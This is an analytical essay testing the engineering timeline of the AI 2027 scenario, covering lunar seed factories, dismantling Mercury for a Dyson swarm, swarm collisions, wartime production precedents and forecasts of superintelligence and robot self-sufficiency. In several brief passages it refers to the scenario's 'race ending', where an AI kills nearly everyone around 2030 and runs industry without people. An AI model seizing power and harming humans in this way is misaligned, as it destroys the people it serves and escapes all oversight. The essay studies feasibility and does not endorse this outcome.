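Even landing on the Moon is still difficult. From 2019 to 2025, thirteen robotic landers attempted a descent. Five landed upright and worked, three ended up on their sides or upside down, and five crashed. The successful ones included all three Chinese landers, so experience seems to help a great deal. A seed factory split across several landers would need nearly all of them to arrive intact, or enough spares to cover the losses.

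### What capable AI would add

Freitas and Gilbreath's team distinguished closure of matter, energy and information. A factory has information closure if it can direct all its own work. In 1980 this looked like one of the hardest requirements, and Metzger's schedule still depends on better robots. It follows a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec that robots would learn about as well as a mouse by 2030 and reason like people by 2050. Superintelligence would meet the requirement as soon as it existed. It would also remove the cost of human operators on Earth and let factories work in the asteroid belt, where remote control is too slow.

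AI could also do much of the design work. Every machine added to fill a gap in a factory's parts list needs parts of its own. If each part requires on average m new ones, the full list is 1 / (1 − m) times as long as the original, which is twice as long when m is 0.5, ten times as long when m is 0.9, and endless when m is 1. The 1980 team had a procedure for working through such lists but found it cumbersome. A superintelligence could search millions of designs for one that has few parts and uses common elements. A good design can save a lot of material, as the difference between 2,984 and 45 kg of soil per kilogram shows.

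AI can find out why a machine failed and tell a robot how to repair it, which answers part of Metzger's worry about a factory without people. But if the repair needs a part that the factory can't make, such as a bearing or a chip, it has to wait for a delivery from Earth. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* adds that an unattended industry must also be able to renew its precision hardware and measuring instruments.

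Intelligence can't substitute for closure of matter, because the factory has to contain the machines that make its parts. A robot economy could avoid much of this problem by sending more equipment. Ten thousand full Starship flights a year would land about 250,000 tonnes on the Moon, 2,500 times the mass of the 1980 seed. That is enough for complete chip factories, including their heavy lithography machines, and starting with that much mass would save more than 11 doublings. The designs by Metzger and the 1980 team are so small because launches were expensive, and an AI with cheap rockets wouldn't have to start that small.

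Lunar industry would still need hardware that had worked on the Moon. Engineers can reproduce the Moon's cold and vacuum in chambers on Earth, but they can't test a large plant there for months in low gravity and charged dust. In *AI 2027*, the robots could begin tests on the Moon in 2028, more than two years before they leave Earth in large numbers, though the story doesn't mention any.

The industry needs 22 doublings to grow from 250,000 tonnes to a trillion, or one or two fewer if its factories make several times their own weight each year. To finish as soon as the race ending requires, it would have to double about every ten weeks. A day and night on the Moon together last 29.5 Earth days, so each set of machines would have to build its successors before going through three lunar nights.

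## Calculations for mining Mercury and building a Dyson swarm

In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* that astronomers could find advanced civilisations by their waste heat. Such a civilisation might keep growing until it used all of its star's light. Its habitat would then hide the star but give off the same energy as infrared radiation, which telescopes on Earth could detect.

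Dyson used the solar system to show that the idea wasn't absurd. An industry growing at 1% a year becomes a trillion times larger in about 3,000 years. The mass of Jupiter, spread over a shell at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would form a layer two to three metres thick. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. Dyson wasn't predicting any of this for our own system. He told an interviewer in 2008 that the sphere was "a little joke", according to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

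A solid shell would collapse. The Sun's gravity would squeeze it with a stress of

GMρ / 2r

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, ρ the shell's density and r its radius. Notes published alongside Dyson's paper on the website Fermat's Library put this at 2.4 trillion pascals for a shell at the Earth's distance, about 24 times what perfect chemical bonds could withstand. Nothing would hold the shell in position either. The Sun's pull on a perfectly even shell cancels out, so after any knock it would drift until it hit the Sun.

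Dyson later explained that he had meant a loose collection of objects on independent orbits, and the review *Dyson Spheres* (2020) also treats a swarm as the realistic version of a Dyson sphere. Orbiting keeps each object from falling into the Sun, so the objects don't need to be very strong. A swarm can also produce power once its first collector is running, and that power can help build the next one.

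### Why Mercury

Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, nearly seven times as much as at Earth's. By mass, the planet is about 70% metal, mainly iron, and 30% silicate rock. It has practically no air, so a mass driver can launch material directly from the surface into space. Escape velocity is 4.25 km per second, so launching a kilogram out of Mercury's gravity takes about 9 megajoules.

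Pulling all of Mercury apart against its own gravity would require 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in 79 minutes. The Sun takes 800 years to emit enough energy to do the same to Jupiter.

Lifting a kilogram off the Moon takes less than a third of the energy needed on Mercury, but the Moon gets much less sunlight and has less than a quarter of Mercury's mass. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) favors Mars over Mercury as the place to make the satellites. But a collector at Mars gets only about a fifteenth as much sunlight as one at Mercury, so an industry that has to power its own growth would need far more collectors there.

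### Taking Mercury apart in 31 years

The best-known calculation is in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They studied how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies, and found that six hours of the Sun's output could launch fusion-powered probes to every galaxy the probes could reach. To capture that output, the civilisation would first need a Dyson swarm.

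The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the surface and launch the material into space, where other machines turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, so the machines can launch more material and build more collectors.

The collectors convert a third of the sunlight they intercept into useful power. A tenth of that power lifts material, and the rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and processing, or is lost. Turning mined material into a working collector in the right orbit takes five years. Half of Mercury's mass is suitable for collectors, and spreading it around the Sun at Mercury's distance gives 3.92 kg per square metre. This is as heavy as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, but Armstrong and Sandberg expect much thinner mirrors on a stiff frame, focusing sunlight on heat engines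 or solar cells.

Under these assumptions, they calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, and that most of the mass would leave in the last four years.

A simpler version of their model shows which assumption matters most. Each square metre of collector lifts enough material in a year for

k = η S f / (E σ)

further square metres. Here η is the efficiency, S the sunlight in watts per square metre, f the share of power used for lifting, E the energy needed to lift a kilogram, and σ the collector's mass per square metre. With the published values, k is about 269 a year. A collector therefore needs only 33 hours to lift the material for another one its own size, and then the material spends five years in processing.

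The table assumes that the machines lift only the usable half of the planet and that each kilogram always takes 9 megajoules. This gives 31.5 years, close to the published result. (If they lift everything and discard half of it in space, it takes about 36 years.)

| Change from the published assumptions | Years to lift a trillion tonnes | Years to lift all of Mercury's usable material |
|---|---|---|
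| None | 14.3 | 31.5 |
| Processing takes 10 years | 24.2 | 56.2 |
| Processing takes 2 years | 6.9 | 14.9 |
| Processing takes 1 year | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| Processing takes 6 months | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Efficiency is twice as high | 12.1 | 28.1 |
| Efficiency is a tenth as high | 23.9 | 50.0 |
| First array covers 100 km² | 10.7 | 27.5 |

Processing time largely determines how long it takes to dismantle Mercury completely. Doubling the processing time adds almost 25 years, while halving the efficiency adds only about four. Spending 1% of the power on lifting instead of 10% has the same effect as a tenfold drop in efficiency.

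Armstrong and Sandberg chose the five-year figure to be cautious, noting that it is much longer than Mercury's 88-day orbit, rather than deriving it from a factory design. They also assume self-replicating machines and AI, which they expect humans to have within "the next few millennia". Their 31-year estimate therefore starts when an automated mine is already working on Mercury, and doesn't include the time needed to invent the mine or get it there.

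### A trillion tons by 2035

The rings in *AI 2027* contain "trillions of tons" of material, so a trillion tonnes, or 10¹⁵ kg, is the smallest amount that roughly fits the story. Mining that much evenly across Mercury would remove a layer less than five millimetres deep. People already extract about 100 billion tonnes of material from the Earth each year, including crops and timber, so digging up a trillion tonnes in four years would take only two and a half times that rate.

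Lifting this mass off Mercury takes 9 × 10²¹ joules. Spread over four years, that is about 71 terawatts, between three and four times the power people use today. Collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun could supply it with an area of 26,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Sicily, if they were 30% efficient and always faced the Sun. Panels lying flat on the ground would need at least three times that area, because a night on Mercury lasts 88 Earth days.

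These figures assume that the mass drivers waste no energy, and they leave out all other uses of energy. If lifting takes only a tenth of the power, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the total is about 710 terawatts and the collectors have to cover slightly more than the area of the United Kingdom. The mass drivers would have to launch 7,900 tonnes every second, which could take 7,900 of them, each launching a one-tonne load every second and drawing nine gigawatts.

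At one kilogram per square metre, a trillion tons would make 10¹⁵ square metres of collectors. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, they would intercept about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ watts, which is nearly 70,000 times the power people use but less than four billionths of the Sun's output. At Mercury's distance, the same collectors would intercept nearly seven times as much, or about one part in 40 million of the Sun's output. Putting them there would also take less energy, about 9 megajoules per kilogram. Sending material from Mercury out to the Earth's distance takes about 55, and the material needs another push on arrival.

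The 2035 rings would therefore be the start of a Dyson swarm. A swarm of the same design at Mercury's distance would have to double another 25 times to surround the Sun. The power produced by a given mass depends on how light the collectors are. At SpaceX's target of 100 kilowatts per tonne, for example, a trillion tonnes of satellites would produce 100,000 terawatts, about 5,000 times human energy use.

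Under the published assumptions, lifting a trillion tonnes takes 14 years, while the race ending allows at most four and a half. Cutting the processing time to one year shortens the lifting to four years, but the last of the material would still need a year of processing.

### The machines behind the collectors

The calculation counts the mass of the collectors but not the mass of the mines, refineries and mass drivers. The first square kilometre of panels, at 3.92 kg per square metre, would weigh less than 4,000 tonnes and supply about three gigawatts. The lunar factory designs use 8 to 100 kilowatts per tonne of equipment, so three gigawatts would run 30,000 to 375,000 tonnes of machinery.

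If the machinery has to grow along with the collectors, most of the industry's output goes into more machinery. With a one-year processing time, lifting the first trillion tonnes of collectors would take 7 to 19 years instead of four. Even this is optimistic, because each tonne of machinery would have to process about 3 to 35 tonnes of material a year, while the 1980 lunar factory was supposed to make only its own weight in a working year. The machinery would also need nearly complete closure, as it would on the Moon.

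Making the collectors may be harder than digging up the material. The rings would have an area of a billion square kilometres, about twice the surface of the Earth. The world makes roughly 3,000 square kilometres of solar panels a year, so making enough for the rings would take more than 300,000 years at that rate. Mirrors would be easier to make than panels, but they would still have to focus light onto an engine or a solar cell.

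Ordinary panels would also overheat. A flat black panel facing the Sun at Mercury's distance settles at about 260°C, and silicon cells lose most of their output at much lower temperatures. Tilting the panels would cool them but also reduce the light they catch. Heat engines can work at higher temperatures, but they have moving parts and need radiators.

Those moving parts would wear out, as would the mass drivers. A driver that launches one load a second fires 32 million times a year. The model assumes that nothing breaks, which is a minor error while the industry doubles every few months but matters more once the rings exist. If satellites last ten years, replacing them takes 100 billion tonnes of new or recycled material every year.

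Waste heat would be easy to manage for the rings but very hard for a full dismantling. Mercury absorbs about 150,000 terawatts of sunlight, so another 710 terawatts would hardly change its average temperature. But if the whole planet were removed in four years and the mass drivers lost a tenth of the energy as heat, the surface would have to reach about 4,000°C to radiate it away, and iron boils below 3,000°C. Keeping the surface at 730°C would make the job take about 1,400 years. One possible solution is to launch the material hot, since each load could carry off its share of the waste heat if it were about 550°C warmer. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the heat of Mercury's core as both a worry and a possible source of power, but they don't set a limit on heating.

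### Getting to Mercury

Only two spacecraft have orbited Mercury, and none has landed intact. The second orbiter, the European and Japanese mission BepiColombo, arrived on 21 November 2026 (Specktor, 2026, *BepiColombo ends 8-year interplanetary journey*). It had left Earth on 20 October 2018. On the way, it flew past Earth once, Venus twice and Mercury six times, covering about 10.2 billion kilometres (Greenwood, 2026, *Spacecraft reaches Mercury after eight-year, 6-billion-mile journey*).

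Reaching Mercury is difficult because a spacecraft speeds up as it falls towards the Sun, and Mercury's gravity is too weak to capture it unless it brakes. BepiColombo used the planets' gravity for much of its braking, which saved fuel.

Engine trouble delayed BepiColombo's arrival at Mercury by more than a year, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Europe's Mercury mission just suffered another thruster glitch at the finish line*. A software fault then ended the final burn early. The spacecraft still reached a stable orbit, and its two science orbiters are due to separate on 9 December, according to ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge*. It arrived more slowly than most planetary missions, using a capture method that nobody had tried at another planet. Science work should begin in April 2027, as Gough (2026) reports in *After More Than 8 Years and Nine Flybys,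 Bepi-Colombo is Orbiting Mercury*.

A direct transfer to Mercury takes about three and a half months rather than eight years, but a lander would have to slow down by about 10.5 km per second on arrival, with no atmosphere to brake against. With methane rockets, each tonne landed requires about 75 tonnes in low Earth orbit, even ignoring the weight of tanks and engines, compared with about four tonnes for the Moon.

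At that ratio, landing 30,000 tonnes of machinery would require putting more than two million tonnes into Earth orbit, nearly 800 times what the world launched in 2025. The robots could instead send a hundredth as much machinery and use it to build the rest, but this would add nearly two years, even with the most power-dense machinery and a one-year processing time. Sending equipment from factories on the Moon would avoid much of the launch cost, but the robots would have to build those factories first.

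Signals take 4 to 12 minutes to travel from Earth to Mercury, so the machines would have to run themselves. Superintelligence could manage that, but it would have no experience of operating a mine where temperatures reach about 430°C by day and fall to about −180°C at night. A polar site would be less extreme, but nobody has tested equipment there either. If the robots didn't send the first test machine until they left Earth in large numbers, three and a half months of the four years would pass before it arrived and they could learn anything from it.

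### Keeping a swarm from destroying itself

Satellites on crossing orbits eventually collide unless something steers them. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated how long that takes. For random orbits in a thick shell, the average time before a given satellite is hit is roughly

t = P / (2πF)

where P is the time it takes to orbit the Sun and F the fraction of the sky, seen from the Sun, that the satellites cover. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance, t is about two months. The destruction could go much faster than that, because every collision produces fragments that hit other satellites. Lacki's simulations give a timescale of about two days.

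The 2035 rings would be far sparser. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, an unguided satellite on a random orbit would last about 45 million years on average before hitting another. But with a trillion one-tonne satellites in the rings, there would still be about 11,000 collisions a year. At Mercury's distance, collisions would be nearly 30 times as frequent.

Arranging the satellites in belts is a sensible way to prevent this. Lacki's safest layout nests circular belts inside one another, each tilted slightly more than the last. Satellites within a belt move in nearly the same direction, so any that touch may just bump or stick together. *Dust to Dust* (2026) also recommends belts, and warns that a full swarm on random orbits would destroy itself immediately if left alone.

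Belts waste space, however, because circular orbits of the same size around the Sun always cross, so each belt needs its own distance from the Sun. Covering the Sun in every direction therefore takes a great many belts or constant traffic control. The planets' gravity also slowly shifts the orbits and can make them cross within millions of years. A working industry could correct for this, so collisions limit how long an abandoned swarm survives more than how fast anyone can build one.

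Some designs use mirrors that hover instead of orbiting. The pressure of sunlight can balance the Sun's gravity if a mirror has a mass of about 1.5 grams per square metre. A full "Dyson bubble" of such mirrors at Mercury's distance would have a mass of about 64,000 trillion tonnes, roughly one part in 5,000 of Mercury's. McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, found that a very large uniform mirror hovering over a star is always unstable, but that putting much of its mass in a supporting ring can make it stable. A bubble made of many small mirrors can also stabilise itself if the cloud is dense enough. Both results come from simplified models that assume perfectly reflecting mirrors and, for the large ones, rigid discs. At 1.5 grams per square metre, an aluminium mirror could be only about half a micrometre thick, including any supports, so making and unfolding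 it may be harder than keeping it in place.

An AI might not build a swarm that uses most of a planet. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) calculates how much useful work or computation a sphere can get from a given mass. Adding mass beyond a small, hot sphere close to the star increases that output very little. If material is hard to collect, the best design may therefore be much smaller than popular pictures of Dyson spheres suggest, but it would need equipment that works at high temperatures.

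### What a swarm would do to the Earth

Solar cells work best when they are cool, which favours a swarm farther from the Sun. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that only a sphere extending beyond the Earth's orbit could keep its cells at a suitable temperature and allow life on Earth to continue. But the Earth would then be inside the sphere and receive heat from it as well as from the Sun. A complete sphere of this kind would warm the Earth by about 140°C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

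Peters's compromise is a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3°C, but it would need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon. If silicon makes up a quarter of Mercury's silicate rock, that is about five times as much as the planet contains.

The rings of 2035 are much too small to cause such problems. Even at Mercury's distance, they would intercept only one part in 40 million of the Sun's light. Warming would matter to people in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* if they later wanted to capture a large share of sunlight.

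### Objections to the whole approach

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build. They admit that estimating "when, how and if" anyone could build a machine is much harder than showing that it is physically possible. Their result is therefore weak evidence for a date, even though they state it as an exact number of days.

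Epoch AI responds to the complaint that exploratory engineering is a "trick that never works" by citing the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who worked out how three satellites above the equator could relay signals around the world about 19 years before anyone did it. Epoch AI also argues that finding a plausible route to a technology is easier than predicting when it will exist. That argument supports the way Armstrong and Sandberg used their model more than it supports taking a date from it.

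Sceptics also object that such a plan has to work perfectly the first time. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that most steps in their larger scheme have alternatives, so a failed design need not stop the project. Their Mercury model tolerates some large errors, since even a tenfold loss of efficiency adds less than 20 years. But if the first batch of collectors fails after a year of processing and the robots have to start again, every later date moves back by a year. A 31-year project could absorb several such failures, but the race ending has at most four and a half years in total.

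## Forecasts and precedents for a compressed schedule

Scenario writers answer nearly every engineering objection by arguing that a superintelligence would need only months or a few years for work that might take human engineers many decades, such as getting a mine working on Mercury. If they are right, the long list of missing inventions matters much less than it seems to.

### The argument for compression

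The forum essay *the future will be weirder than that* assumes that another 500 years of human research would produce at least self-replicating probes, because such machines are possible in theory. If AI does research a hundred times as fast, the same work would take five years. To illustrate this speed, the essay imagines a year in which the Wright brothers fly in November and the First World War starts in December.

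Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR expects even less delay. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, she writes that a vast population of superhuman AIs would build still more capable successors. After a year or two of this, they would probably have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology".

Economic growth has also sped up before, with rates rising by several orders of magnitude over human history, according to *AI 2027*. As a precedent for converting factories quickly, it cites the Second World War, when the United States turned car plants into aircraft and tank plants. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives the best-known case, Ford's Willow Run factory near Detroit, which was making a bomber an hour three years after the government first asked for the factory.

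Ford had nearly unlimited money, government support, talented managers and long experience of building and staffing factories. Scott Alexander argues that a superintelligence would have all of these. Investors would fund it, and fear of China would win over the government. It could buy the factories, since by 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all American car companies except Tesla combined. He also thinks it matters that the scenario's AI becomes superintelligent through software alone, because it could then apply its full abilities to an unchanged industrial world, whereas slightly better AIs would have to wait for new factories at every step.

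Alexander sums up the claim as saying that wartime conversion took officials in the 1940s three years and would take a superintelligence one. *AI 2027* goes further in a footnote, estimating that conversion would run about five times as fast as it did in the war, but it calls this a reasonable guess that is very uncertain. Alexander is sceptical, though he admits he can object only "based on vague heuristics".

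### The half that nobody has studied

In Epoch AI's essay, JS Denain and Anson Ho, speaking only for themselves, divide the compression argument into two claims. The first is that once AI does all AI research, it will soon far surpass human experts. They find this quite plausible, or at least see no bottleneck clearly strong enough to prevent it. The second is that enough of these AIs could build almost anything within a couple of years, which assumes that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main constraint on technology. They don't know whether that is true. A nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe, whoever does the work, so the answer should depend on the invention.

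Their method is to define one technology, specify the AIs and estimate how long those AIs would need to develop it. The technology could be a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local material and launches them at a large fraction of the speed of light. Each AI might be able to replace a remote worker and run on one H100 chip. Varying these assumptions shows how much the estimate depends on them.

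Some object that economists have already forecast AI's effects, but Denain and Ho reply that economic output is a poor guide to particular technologies. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, we still wouldn't know whether anyone had reached the stars. Measured growth could even slow under full automation. Others object that nobody can model a superintelligence, but economists already get useful results by modeling AI with only human abilities, and some of them predict growth of more than 30% a year.

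They answer the remaining objection, that the future is too uncertain for such work, by citing Tsiolkovsky's rockets and Clarke's satellites. Clarke's case shows that this approach can correctly identify what physics allows and still get the machine wrong. His 1945 plan had the right orbit, but he expected the relay stations to have crews. Transistors, which nobody had invented yet, made unmanned satellites practical.

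These questions still get little attention. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill ask why growth in physical industry gets about 1% as much attention as AI improving itself.

### Design, testing, construction and travel

The method can be tried on a first mining plant for the Moon or Mercury. Suppose that human engineers need five years to design it. They then spend six months building a prototype, send it off, run it through one local day and night, and correct whatever failed. The total time is

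T = D / s + n × (B / c + J + E)

D is the time people need for design, and s is the factor by which AI speeds it up. B is the time people need to build a prototype, and c is the factor by which building speeds up. J is the journey time, E is the test time, and n is the number of prototypes that have to be sent one after another.

The AI in this example designs a hundred times as fast as people and builds five times as fast, the figure *AI 2027* gives for converting factories. It can't change the travel time, which is three days to the Moon and about three and a half months to Mercury, or the length of a day-night cycle, which is 29.5 Earth days on the Moon and 176 on Mercury.

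| | People, four prototypes | AI, four prototypes | AI, one prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 7.4 years | 10 months | 3 months |
| Mercury | 10.1 years | 3.5 years | 11 months |

These are round numbers for a made-up project, and they leave out waiting for launch windows. In this example, the same AI speeds up the lunar plant ninefold but the Mercury plant less than threefold, because most of the AI's time on the Mercury plant goes into travel and testing.

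The number of prototypes matters far more than how fast the AI thinks. With four prototypes, the robots in the race ending would have less than a year left to build the entire industry, compared with more than three years if one were enough. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligent designers need much less trial and error than people do, which means a low n in this formula.

Engineers can lower it by heating and cooling parts quickly in a vacuum chamber instead of waiting for Mercury to turn, and by sending twenty variants on one flight. But some faults only appear after another fault has been fixed, and a machine that has to last ten years may fail in its third. Spacecraft can also travel faster if they use more propellant. This would help a good deal for the asteroid belt, since the route to Ceres, its largest object, takes about 15 months when using the least propellant.

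### Bombers and Moon rockets

American factories made about 5,900 aircraft in 1939 and 96,300 in 1944. Output doubled four times in five years, or once every 15 months, and tonnage rose faster because the planes got heavier. The growth was nearly over by 1944, when output rose only 12% from the year before.

Five times that pace would be one doubling every three months. Over the four to four and a half years available in the race ending, yearly payload would double 16 to 18 times from its 2025 level, reaching between 190 and 750 million tonnes. The larger figure is less than a thousandth of a trillion tonnes a year. Building the rings would therefore require growth well beyond the scenario's own wartime comparison, sustained over many more doublings than the four in the real wartime boom.

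The growth ended partly because it relied on converting car companies, which already had buildings, machine tools, suppliers and trained workers. Once these were making aircraft, further growth required new ones. Mercury has no existing industry to convert.

Ford also had a product to copy, another company's B-24 bomber, which had first flown in December 1939, more than a year before Ford started on Willow Run. Even so, the plant struggled for so long that people nicknamed it "Will It Run?". The B-29 is a closer match for a space factory because it was a new design. The army ordered prototypes in 1940, and the first flew in September 1942. Even with wartime urgency and ample money, the bomber took nearly four years from that order to enter combat, in June 1944, and its engines still tended to catch fire.

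Apollo is the best precedent for doing something new in space on a deadline. President Kennedy set the goal in May 1961, and astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, a little over eight years later. At its peak the programme employed about 400,000 people, and NASA received more than 4% of federal spending.

NASA approved its Moon rocket, the Saturn V, in January 1962, and the rocket first flew in November 1967. It carried the first landing crew on its sixth flight. Starship has flown fifteen times and reached orbit twice, though it is also trying to be reusable. Much of the Saturn V's trial and error happened on the ground, so its low flight count is weaker support for a low n than it looks. Unstable combustion kept destroying the rocket's main engine, the F-1, and engineers needed about 2,000 full-scale firings to fix it. A superintelligence with better simulations might have managed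 with far fewer. It would also have avoided the 20 months that NASA lost after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, because a robot factory carries no crew.

The heaviest load in orbit also grew quickly in the early space age, from Sputnik's 84 kg in 1957 to more than 100 tonnes on the first Saturn V, ten doublings in ten years. It then stopped growing for half a century because governments had no use for anything larger. An AI trying to put material in orbit wouldn't stop for that reason. But the early space age moved very little mass by the scenarios' standards. All six Apollo landings together put less than 50 tonnes on the Moon, under half the mass of the 1980 seed factory.

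### Announced dates and actual dates

Apollo met its deadline, which is unusual. The last column below shows the actual wait divided by the promised wait. For goals not yet reached, it uses the wait up to December 2026.

| Goal | Announced | Target | Reached | Actual wait ÷ promised wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans on the Moon | May 1961 | End of 1969 | July 1969 | 0.95 |
| Space station with a permanent crew | January 1984 | Within ten years | November 2000 | 1.7 |
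| First flight of NASA's Space Launch System | October 2010 | End of 2016 | November 2022 | 1.9 |
| First flight of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy | April 2011 | 2013 | February 2018 | 2.5 |
| Starship in orbit | September 2019 | Within six months | September 2026 | 14 |
| Americans back on the Moon | March 2019 | Within five years | Not yet | More than 1.5 |
| Two SpaceX cargo ships on Mars | September 2017 | 2022 | Not yet | More than 1.7 |
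| SpaceX crew on Mars | September 2017 | 2024 | Not yet | More than 1.2 |

Elon Musk said on 28 September 2019 that Starship might reach orbit in less than six months, and it did so exactly seven years later. The comparison is a little harsh, because SpaceX had come close to orbital speed by 2024 and chose to stop short of orbit. The target dates for Mars have also moved repeatedly. In 2024, Musk was aiming to launch ships around the end of 2026 for uncrewed landings, but Starship has made only two orbital flights so far, both carrying Starlink satellites.

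Apart from Apollo and the extreme case of Starship, big projects have taken roughly twice as long as their backers promised, or longer. If the race ending also took twice as long, the rings would come 14 years after superintelligence instead of seven. But treating that delay as a forecast of the ending's error would be wrong.

Companies and politicians announce early dates to attract money and support, and budget fights caused some of these delays. An AI that owned its factories would have neither problem, but it would still face the technical surprises that caused the other delays.

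Forecasts about AI itself have tended to err in the opposite direction. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress the most, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Driverless cars, which combine software with machinery, came late. Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, recalls promises from 2012 that everyone would have one by 2017, and counts them in only about ten of the world's 20,000 cities. A good record in forecasting software is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on dates for mines and rockets.

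### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect machinery and institutions to determine how quickly change happens. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a new species. *What will be left for us to work on?*, from a publication also called AI as Normal Technology, separates invention from two later steps, product development and adoption. After physicists worked out the principles of electricity, companies had to develop electrical appliances, which people then adopted gradually.

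In November 2026, after another year of rapid progress, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that advanced AI will transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit this transformation more than the AI's abilities will. They reject the idea that superintelligence would remove such bottlenecks and compress a century of progress into a few years.

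Alexander's answer is special economic zones, where governments could let AIs fill a stretch of desert with factories, although he concedes that the first factories would have to be existing car plants in ordinary cities. *AI 2027* addresses raw material shortages with seabed strip-mining by robots and new chemistry for low-grade ores. These replies deal with permits and shortages better than they deal with the time it takes to get a new machine working.

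The diffusion argument matters more for space in the slowdown ending, where people stay in charge and their institutions could slow every stage. In the race ending, no human organisations are left by the time the robots spread through the solar system, so human institutions can only delay the earlier stages.

### Forecasts of robots and of space industry

Few people have made numerical forecasts for the space stages. Terzi and Nicoli forecast that the yearly payload launched will rise less than sevenfold by 2040, but they assume no superintelligence. Surveys and forecasting platforms offer little on lunar factories or Dyson swarms, and forecasters have little reason to answer carefully when a question may take decades to settle.

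The nearest substitute is a pair of personal forecasts in Asterisk. Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee each estimated when AI will be self-sufficient, meaning it could keep its power plants, mines and chip factories running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it a less than 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10–20%.

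The race ending requires self-sufficiency by mid-2030, when the AI kills nearly everyone. Cotra gives even odds of self-sufficiency by about 2036, by which time the rings are supposed to be finished. This may only reflect her uncertainty about when AI research will be automated, so it doesn't contradict her claim about the year or two after that. Still, one of the boldest forecasters of a compressed schedule puts the robot economy later than *AI 2027* does.

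Lee and Cotra disagree about what most limits today's robots. Cotra suspects that software limits them more than hardware does. Lee points to hands without a good sense of touch and to repairs, since a robot is uneconomical if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week. He expects 10 to 20 years between a fully capable prototype and a hundred million or a billion affordable robots. Starting from the roughly 16,000 humanoids that manufacturers made in 2025, that would mean one doubling every 7 to 19 months, so even Lee's more sceptical timetable is about as fast as wartime aircraft production.

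Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, the skills workers have that aren't in manuals. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AIs on those jobs because doing so is profitable, and that capable AIs could relearn the rest by trial and error. A scenario in which an AI kills its workers in 2030 assumes that Cotra is right.

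### A moving date for superintelligence

The *AI 2027* team changed its forecasts several times in 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team has also had to correct newspapers that described it as certain about 2027. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project) says the team "cannot confidently predict a specific year".

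The largest change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by that month had been less than 4%. They now expect an AI that can replace all human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

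*AI 2027* allows four months between the automated researcher and superintelligence. In the team's simpler models, the researcher arrives between July 2027 and mid-2028, so the same gap would put superintelligence between late 2027 and late 2028.

Narayanan doubts that automating individual tasks will produce such a leap. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects people to keep doing the work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify in advance. He also notes that the highest level of automation in Anthropic's own chart is still at 0%.

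Whoever is right, this evidence is about AI research and has almost no bearing on robots. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) lists self-improving AI, superintelligence and a rapid transformation of the world as three separate claims, and METR's estimate bears mainly on the first. The estimate can change when the space stages start, but not how long they take.

| Superintelligence arrives | A million robots a month | Robots leave Earth | Rings around the Sun |
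|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027, as in *AI 2027* | End of 2028 | Mid-2030 to early 2031 | By 2035 |
| December 2028 | End of 2029 | Mid-2031 to early 2032 | By 2036 |
| December 2032 | End of 2033 | Mid-2035 to early 2036 | By 2040 |

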